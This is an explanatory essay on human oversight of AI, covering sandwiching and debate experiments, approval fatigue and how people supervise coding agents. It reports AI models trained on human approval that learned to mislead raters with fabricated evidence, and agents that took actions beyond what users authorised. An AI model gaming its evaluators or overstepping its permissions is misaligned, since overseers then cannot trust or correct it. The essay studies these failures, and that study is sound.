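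Faas and colleagues describe four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose for effective oversight. Overseers must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of themselves (for example, not exhausted), and want to do the job properly. Competence and training mainly help overseers recognise problems. An expert can still be unable to intervene if the software has no way to reverse a decision, or can stop caring if checking an AI's work all day is too dull.

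In their framework, Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This means accepting Green's main point, because an organisation would then need evidence that its oversight works and couldn't rely on the overseer's qualifications alone.

### Choosing overseers

Organisations could get some of this evidence by testing the people they plan to appoint. Yu and colleagues recommend something similar for radiologists, since experience doesn't predict which of them will benefit from AI. Hospitals may need to measure how each radiologist performs with AI on realistic cases.

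Such a test should include plenty of right answers. Suppose a hospital's AI is right 95% of the time and two candidates each have an r of 0.80. The first accepts 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the second accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Over 1,000 cases they would leave these errors:

| | AI errors left uncorrected | New errors introduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
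| No overseer | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| First candidate | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Second candidate | 18 | 38 | 56 |

The second candidate is much better at catching the AI's errors but introduces so many new ones that more errors remain than with no overseer. The hospital might still prefer this candidate if the AI's errors, such as missed cancers, are worse than the ones an overseer introduces, such as unnecessary scans. In this example, the second candidate does less harm overall if an uncorrected AI error is more than about three times as bad as a new one.

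Subject experts need not do all the overseeing. Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect failures in AI systems. But little evidence supports using oversight experts alone to check individual answers. Familiarity with AI did not predict which of Yu and colleagues' radiologists benefited, or who followed wrong advice in the aircraft task. Someone who can't read a mammogram will also have a low r, and can do little after rejecting a rating except pass the case to a radiologist.

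Oversight experts could be more useful for spotting patterns across many cases. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner and the AI's error rate rises from 2% to 6%. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would see about three errors a day instead of one, if they noticed them all, and might attribute the increase to chance. Someone auditing 1,000 scans would find about 60 errors instead of 20, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the auditor would still need radiologists to determine which of the AI's answers were wrong.

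Gaube and colleagues suggest roughly this division of work. For an AI that looks for bleeding on brain scans, for example, radiologists or emergency doctors review the AI's findings for each patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance. But each person may assume that another will catch an error, and adding a second person did not help in Skitka's flight simulator. A hospital would therefore have to use planted errors to test the whole arrangement as well as the people in it.

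## Checking work one could not have done

A radiologist who doubts an AI's rating can read the mammogram again. Liam Price could do nothing comparable with the proof ChatGPT gave him, and many people ask a model for help precisely because they can't do the work themselves. A simple argument suggests that such people can't oversee the model at all:

1. Judging an output takes the same knowledge as producing it.
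2. The overseer doesn't have that knowledge.
3. So the overseer approves wrong outputs about as often as right ones, and their approval carries little information.

In the simplified model of joint accuracy, an overseer accepts right answers at rate s and wrong answers at rate f. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an approved answer is right = odds before approval × s/f

If an AI is right three times out of four, the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 1. An overseer who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises those odds to 9 to 1 for approved answers, so 90% of them are right. One who accepts 90% of both leaves the odds at 3 to 1, however carefully they read. If the argument is correct, the ratio of the two acceptance rates, s/f, will be close to 1 for non-experts, which experiments can test.

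### Does judging take the same knowledge as producing?

For some tasks, checking the work clearly doesn't require the expertise needed to do it. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. The overseer still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture, which takes some mathematics, though usually much less than finding the proof.

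Code with complete tests is similar, but complete tests are rare, and writing them takes knowledge of how programs fail. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students with Python experience to judge programs written by a model. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark the problems came from has about 34 per problem. In the main study, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

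A diagnosis often can't be tested right away, because the patient may recover even if it is wrong, and the truth may take weeks to emerge. Judging it today requires weighing the other possible explanations, which is much of the work of making a diagnosis. Still, judging can take somewhat less knowledge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that specialists who can't give the right answer can often rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist may not know what is causing a patient's fatigue but be sure that it isn't the heart.

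Research plans may be harder still, because even the people who write them often can't tell which will work. A close parallel is the A/B test, in which a company shows different users different versions of a web page to see which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 professionals with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests tried to predict the results of 50 tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. Their confident predictions were no more accurate. Here, the knowledge needed to produce the work wasn't enough to judge it.

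The first premise therefore fails in both directions. How much an overseer needs to know about a subject depends largely on whether there is a reliable way to check the work without relying on their own judgement of the subject.

### GPQA and the knowledge non-experts lack

The second premise is easier to defend. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs averaged 65%, while skilled non-experts averaged 34% even with access to the web. It gives these figures for the 198 hardest questions, but other accounts give them for the full set. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. If people guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts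 about 53%.

The best model score is now 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. Suppose an overseer attempts each question and approves the model's answer only if it matches their own. A non-expert would approve 34% of the model's right answers and about 22% of its wrong ones, if the non-expert's own errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Right answers would then be about 1.5 times as likely to be approved as wrong ones (s/f ≈ 1.5), so approval would raise the chance that an answer is right only from 96.3% to 97.6%. For an expert, s/f would be about 5.6 and the chance would rise to 99.3%. These figures probably overstate how much approval helps, because people may well choose the same wrong options as the model. The non-expert would also reject two-thirds of the right answers, and the expert about a third.

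Experts may also know less than the model. Zhang and colleagues cite a test on which a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. They conclude that experts, too, are losing the ability to evaluate models reliably. The scores alone don't establish this, since someone who couldn't answer a question may still be able to check the answer. But experts have a mixed record, at best, of catching errors in their own fields.

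In practice, overseers would also read the model's reasoning and ask it questions. GPQA shows what non-experts know before they get the model's help, and other experiments measure how much that help narrows the gap between them and experts.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a type of experiment called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe it roughly as follows:

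1. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than a typical person but performs less reliably than an expert.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, without any help from experts or anything experts have written.
3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
4. Experts grade the result and compare it with what they could have got from the model themselves.
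5. The researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment, until non-experts succeed at the first attempt.

For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a doctor or a medical book, and doctors would then grade the advice. If a method keeps working on questions that experts can grade, we have some reason to trust it on questions that no expert can grade.

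Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, in which participants could only chat with the model and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many subjects, and the other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each. The results come from only four people per group, because the researchers excluded a fifth from each for doing too well without the model. The design required this, but it makes the model's help look more useful.

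| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Participants thought this was because they had learned to cross-examine the model. They asked for facts before asking for an answer, asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and cleared the conversation between questions so that the model couldn't just match its earlier answers.

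But a much simpler strategy, with no checking of the model, would have done about as well on MMLU. A score of 57.2% on four-option questions is what one would expect from someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest. If that person answered the questions they knew and copied the model's direct answers to the others, they would score about 76%, almost exactly what the pairs scored. This assumes the model was equally accurate on both sets of questions. On QuALITY the same strategy would give about 72%, slightly below the actual score. Participants could check the model's answers there by asking it for a quotation and searching for it in the story.

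Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected the same thing. They reanalysed the data and found that, on MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This may partly be because people ask more about hard questions. But if the gains came mostly from people knowing things the model didn't, such gains will shrink as models learn more.

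#### Sandwiching with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's direct answer was right for three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Participants also received written advice on the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful.

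Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its direct answers. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong and sided with the model on the other 62.5%. Their overall score implies that they sided with about 82% of its right answers. The ratio of these two rates, s/f, is therefore about 1.3, and a participant's agreement raised the chance that the model was right from 75% to 80%.

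Approval therefore carried only a little information, and even this figure may overstate the participants' ability. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Doing this takes skill with AI but little knowledge of law or medicine. But it wouldn't work against a model that was consistently wrong, and newer models may contradict themselves less.

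More time and web access did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 similar questions after seeing GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. They were right about 74% of the time. Research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they counted each detail they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

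Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and scored 73% overall. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answer. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer lowered scores, but these two results suggest that some non-experts can learn enough in 20 minutes to judge a question. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends partly on the overseer's time and talent.

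All of these tests used multiple-choice questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a more realistic task, in which a non-expert asks a model to write the requirements for a piece of software and an expert evaluates them. The non-expert can't fully specify what they want, so the task is difficult even before there are requirements to check.

### Debate and critique

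Researchers have also tried to make the judge's task easier. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If so, the judge only needs to know enough to recognise a flaw when the other side points it out, not enough to find it alone.

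Parrish and colleagues published the first experiments in 2022 and found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, people who had read a long story argued about it before judges who had not, using short quotations as evidence. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% in a baseline without debate. With only one adviser, stronger models made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with these models more often whichever answer the models argued for.

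In both of these more successful experiments, however, the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. Quotations from the text gave the judges solid facts that took only ordinary reading skills to understand. But a judge of a debate about virology may find the evidence itself hard to understand.

Later experiments tested debate on factual claims about the world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard a single adviser.

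In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and each judge saw one debate. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly after consultancy.

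Much of this improvement only made up for a low starting score, because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Judges who dropped their beliefs and guessed would have scored 50%. The percentages correspond to 53 of 92 judges being right after the debate, which is not clearly better than guessing. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than among the A/B testers. In a larger pool of judges, 61.3% were right overall. Among the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75.0% were right. A weighted vote of several judges was right 65.3% of the time, and letting judges discuss the case first did not improve this.

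Even a judge who can follow both sides may be swayed by rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge a debate about a detective story they had not read. One side blamed the real culprit and the other blamed an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side also used a trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers tested only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

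Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiments with hidden texts, in which judges also did well when they had something concrete to rely on.

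Debate therefore assumes that the judge can recognise a decisive point and won't be swayed by how a debater presents it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that it also assumes both debaters argue in earnest. That study tested four oversight methods with AI models as the overseers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate worked best for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI. However, all four methods succeeded less often as the overseen AI grew stronger.

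Critique is a simpler aid, in which a model lists possible faults in an output and the person checks them. This can direct attention to places the person wouldn't have looked, but the person still has to tell real faults from imaginary ones. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment tested something similar by also giving half of the freelancers a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested researching. Those freelancers scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Experts thought only about half of the questions marked as high priority were likely to help, but the freelancers had no way of knowing which half. A better critic might have helped more. However, Recchia and colleagues cite research in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs even when they could write correct ones, so a model that is good at a task won't necessarily be a good critic.

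### Giving people the part they can do

Another approach is to divide the work so that people handle only what they are good at. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini. The 1,886 questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and detecting deception.

On the questions used for the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always knowing when to trust the people would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Using the people's answer when the model's confidence was low raised it to only 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that could easily be chance. The model's confidence was often as high when it was wrong as when it was right, so it was a poor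 guide to when to use the people's answer.

The researchers also tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the model was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. When the model was right, seeing its answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points (p = 0.006). When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.213). People also tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct. The assistance therefore mostly led people to right answers the model would have given anyway, whereas an overseer is most useful when the model is wrong.

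The second kind of assistance, subtask delegation, is a form of decomposition. The model split each question into an average of nearly nine parts, passed the parts where its confidence was low, around a fifth, to a person, and then combined all the answers. Subtask delegation didn't show the same lopsided pattern. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues attribute the difference to people not seeing the model's answers, but they describe a method in which people did see its proposed answers to the parts.

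With delegation, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on fact-finding, but fell by 41.7 points on GPQA. These figures come from only 122 questions across eight sets, so they are imprecise. But the pattern makes sense, because a person can find one fact in a story without understanding the rest, while every part of a graduate physics question may still require knowledge of physics.

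Delegation did not improve the detection of deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might have a hidden motive, the model produced subtasks about gardening, none of which was to judge whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Decomposition depends on each part being within the judge's ability and on the parts together covering what matters, and a judge who sees only one part can't tell whether something important is missing. This limitation is especially serious for people who monitor AI agents, since they may be looking for deception.

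Unfortunately, the method failed on deception, where people had the most to add. On one of the deception sets, they did slightly better than the model (83.3% against 81.7%). They noticed attempts to manipulate people, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. All the participants were laypeople, and specialists might have added more on the other sets.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people often made a better AI's results worse, helps explain why the overall gains were so small. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, a person and an AI working together outperformed either alone when the person was better than the AI. Working together also tended to reduce accuracy on decision tasks and improve results on content creation tasks. Studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect in either direction. A non-expert who approves or rejects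 an expert-level AI's work is making a decision in a field where the AI is better, which is the least promising situation for combining the two.

### When developers train on approval

So far we have treated f as a property of the overseer, but training models on people's approval can raise it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, the model can earn higher ratings by producing more of them.

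Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs.

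| Task and source of the ratings | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ratings from general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running a few tests, which the wrong programs were now more likely to pass. In the first reading experiment, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after the models' training, which is worse than random guessing.

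The study's design partly produced the programming result. No large set of human ratings was available, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, as a stand-in for the checks people make. Both models were also very small by current standards. Three minutes is very little time for a 5,000-word passage, and people with more time might have been harder to mislead. But the participants were experienced readers and programmers, and they put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' outputs as the untrained ones'.

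This is a worse problem for anyone who relies on approval than the original argument suggests. An overseer who could at first tell right answers from wrong ones can lose much of that ability without becoming less skilled or careful, because training has changed which errors the model makes. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being right, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

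## How skilled and unskilled users supervise AI agents

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged whether one answer at a time was right. An AI agent instead carries out a long series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing documents, and each step builds on earlier ones. Its supervisor has to decide when to check the work, as well as whether it is right.

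Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to clean a company's sales records and forecast next year's sales. If the user spends ten seconds approving each action, the approvals take 33 minutes. Even if each action has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is only 13%. An early error can also be hard to see later. If the agent deletes the refunds at step 12, the remaining 188 steps may be flawless and the final chart will look normal.

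Users can approve each action in advance. This can prevent harm, but it takes the most attention, and a single command often makes little sense out of context. They can instead watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, which helps only if they notice in time. Or they can inspect the result at the end, which is too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

### Approval fatigue

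By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and that repeated requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% figure is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are presumably harmless and a careful user would accept them. If 1% of requests are harmful, a user who refused all of those and accepted 93.9% of the harmless ones would accept 93% overall, the same as a user who accepted every harmful request and 92.9% of the harmless ones. As with radiologists' responses to AI advice, we need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong actions.

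Even an attentive user has to understand what an agent is asking to do in order to supervise it. In one example adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. An experienced programmer who read the command could see that it would affect the server, but a novice who didn't understand it would have little reason to refuse it.

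### What experienced Claude Code users do

Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more. People with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, and more experienced users do so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

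This kind of experience may build AI skill, but it is a poor measure of domain expertise, since a designer and a data scientist could both have 750 sessions. Anthropic's later analysis of Claude Code rated users' expertise in the task, but it measured whether sessions succeeded, not whether users caught errors.

Anthropic thinks experienced users no longer check every step, but monitor the work and have better instincts about when to step in. A less favourable reading is that they have become complacent because Claude has usually been right, and that they interrupt mostly for other reasons. When Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. These figures cover all users, so they don't show whether experienced users'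 interruptions were better judged.

Interruptions may also replace refusals, since someone who approves each action can stop Claude by saying no. If users refuse 7% of approval requests and see two requests in a turn, they will refuse at least one in about 14% of turns, more than the experienced users' 9% interruption rate. Unless Anthropic's count of interruptions includes refusals, experienced users could be stepping in less often overall. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

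It is also unclear whether more or fewer interventions would be better. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as progress, and the rise among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations could be right, but the number of interventions can't confirm either.

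Imagine two users who approve everything automatically. Each has 1,000 turns, 100 of which contain a serious error, and each interrupts 90 times. The first user recognises trouble, and 70 of the interruptions stop an error. The second interrupts out of impatience, and only 9 of the interruptions happen to stop an error. Both users would have the same approval and interruption rates in the logs. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which turns contained errors, either by planting the errors themselves or by tracing later failures back to their source.

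Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Approval fatigue supports that advice, but the study doesn't show that watching and interrupting works better. One compromise is to ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, so people would get about 8 requests per 1,000 actions. But irreversible actions can be hard to recognise. Deleting a branch, for example, is reversible only if someone kept a copy.

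Agents can also ask for help. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful for a novice who doesn't know where to look, but they cover only the problems the model detects.

### An early error that experts missed

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company supervise GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same data-science hiring test. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. The researchers knew what was likely to go wrong. Participants had 30 minutes to complete the test and thought aloud as they worked.

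Participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to create a substitute for that information. Without guidance, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same data it then used to make predictions. For instance, it might count everyone with few meetings as having left, then use the number of meetings to "predict" who left. The resulting model has a measured accuracy of 90% or more but has learned nothing about who leaves. Data scientists call this error label leakage.

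Participants who delegated more produced more complete work but understood it less. Those whom the researchers rated as keeping more control tended to have less complete notebooks (a rank correlation of −0.59) and to give better answers to questions about how the model worked (0.73). For example, a designer who sent only two prompts finished everything but could not explain the result at all, while a data scientist who understood everything completed an eighth of the work.

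The eight people who rated their own expertise highest averaged 51% on understanding, compared with 22% for the other twelve. Four of the experts steered the method themselves and reviewed the output critically, which none of the novices did. But one expert handed the job to three more agents and ran out of time before reviewing their work. Only two experts finished a working analysis with example outputs, compared with six novices.

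According to the abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% on validity and the others 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Slow, careful people also had fewer chances to make the main error, label leakage, because it requires building a model and five of the 20 participants never got that far.

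Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 built one with label leakage, and none of the 11 noticed. They were four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices, so the two rates would have been identical if one more novice had avoided the error. Two novices asked agents to check the work and still did not catch the leakage.

Afterwards, participants checked another analysis for flaws without AI help. Most of them caught errors that were visible in the text, such as the exclusion of everyone who had not adopted the tool under study. Almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. For example, all 20 participants missed that the analysis reported a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, and then discussed what a negative correlation would mean.

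A study this small can show that people with relevant expertise can miss an agent's early mistake, and suggest how, but it can't establish how often this happens or how much expertise helps. Ma and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis-generating". The experts also tended to trust AI more, and only one was classed as sceptical, so it is hard to separate the effects of expertise and trust. The time limit probably made it harder to both finish the task and understand it, since real job applicants had several days. Poor understanding of the task could also have led people to delegate, rather than the other way round.

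### Shortcuts that experienced developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents at work. Most had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

The experienced users interviewed did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small pieces finish quickly. This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users actively monitor agents, although some interviewees did use rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

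Developers did most of their checking at the end, when they took four shortcuts. One was to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, which saves reading the code but misses any departure from the plan. Another was to rely on passing tests. Tests are quick to check and often informative, but if the agent writes them, it can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

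Developers also skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes. An experienced developer may well notice an unnecessary function this way, but skimming would probably not reveal label leakage, where every line can look reasonable and the problem is how two distant parts of the code interact.

The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know well. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had known for a month or less, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". This developer had plenty of AI skill and general programming experience but little expertise in Go. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed, which is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

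Some developers refused to take shortcuts when the stakes were high. One read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would need to know exactly what the code did. But an agent may change other parts of the code each time it fixes something, so a careful reviewer has to start again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the shortcuts are necessary adaptations because nobody can check everything. Their interviews can't measure how many errors got through, and people may describe their habits inaccurately. In the study by Ma and colleagues, seven of the 12 novices said they normally kept more control than they did in the session, and none said they normally kept less. The unfamiliar task may explain part of this difference. Experienced developers seem aware of the risk of missing errors. In a survey of 21 coding-agent users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle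 bugs that pass review, yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones.

### When there is too much to read

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

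Hochstein (2026) gives the report's figures by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. The figures assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and the last column shows how much of the output someone could read in ten hours a week.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share readable in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
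| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

A week has only 168 hours. Much of this output may not need reading, such as an agent's notes on files it has opened, but checking a page usually takes longer than reading it. Anthropic uses agents far more than most companies do, so these figures may show where other workplaces are heading rather than where they are now.

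More careful checking would slow the agents further. The agents already spend about 80% of the time in staff sessions waiting for a person, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. They are also poor at showing which of their requests matter. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children, one of whom wants a juice box opened and sounds as upset as another who is bleeding.

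So far, there is no clear sign that the volume has made Anthropic's code worse. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. But engineers reverse only the mistakes they find, so errors could increase unnoticed if they review code less carefully.

One response is to have other agents do the checking. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers delegated review more than any other supervisory task, but kept some of it to maintain their own understanding. Automated checks also miss problems. Anthropic built a system that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user, and it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic says the system is much safer than having no checks but arguably worse than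 careful manual approval. Somebody had refused or flagged all 52 actions, so the test is weak evidence of how the system handles those that nobody noticed.

Skill at recognising errors helps much less when people can read only a fraction of the output. Suppose an expert spots 90% of the errors they read and a novice spots 40%. If both read everything, the expert finds 90% of all errors and the novice 40%, a difference of 50 percentage points. If both read a random 2%, the expert finds 1.8% and the novice 0.8%, a difference of one point. But an expert may also know where to look. If the expert picks a 2% that contains 30% of the errors, they find 27% of all errors.

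Expertise can also help users prevent errors before the agent has produced any work to check. In the hiring test, a user could have told the agent at the start not to make predictions from the information it had used to decide who left. That instruction could have prevented the label leakage without anyone reading the code, but only someone who knew about the problem would have thought to give it.

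No study here measures how well experts choose what to check, or how many errors their instructions prevent. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers now emphasise autonomy and judgement more, relative to technical expertise. But judging where an analysis is likely to go wrong may depend on knowing the subject. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the only two people who noticed or deliberately avoided the leakage were expert data scientists.

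## Whether using AI builds or erodes the skill to check it

The two data scientists who noticed or avoided the label leakage had presumably learned about it by building models themselves. Someone starting the job today can leave the modelling to an agent and may never make the mistakes that taught older colleagues what to look for. But they can also ask the agent to explain label leakage, so it isn't obvious whether using AI makes people better or worse at checking it.

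### Three outcomes that studies often merge

Using AI could change how well people perform with it (joint accuracy in the simplified model), how well they later perform without it (roughly r), and how well they judge its output (reflected in the acceptance rates s and f).

Using AI can affect performance, learning and the ability to spot errors differently. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skill, describes a randomised study of 117 university students in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no significant difference to what the students learned. Similarly, a programmer who hasn't written code by hand for a year might write it slowly but still recognise a bug at once.

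Few studies measure the ability to judge AI output, which is the only skill that directly affects oversight. How well people perform without AI also matters, because someone who rejects a wrong answer usually has to find a better one.

### Patent lawyers reviewing an AI draft

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, came closest to measuring how well people judge AI output after months of real use. They randomly gave 90 of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms an AI writing tool from Google Labs for three months, while the other 43 worked without it. The tool could rewrite passages, insert new text and criticise a draft, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper.

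After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention, and those who had the tool could use it. At 90 days, everyone also reviewed a patent draft without using AI. The researchers had generated this draft with AI, and it contained many errors of substance and style. The lawyers corrected five sections and wrote five to ten comments on the draft's strengths and weaknesses. In this kind of review, patent lawyers look for words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Two lawyers from a separate firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

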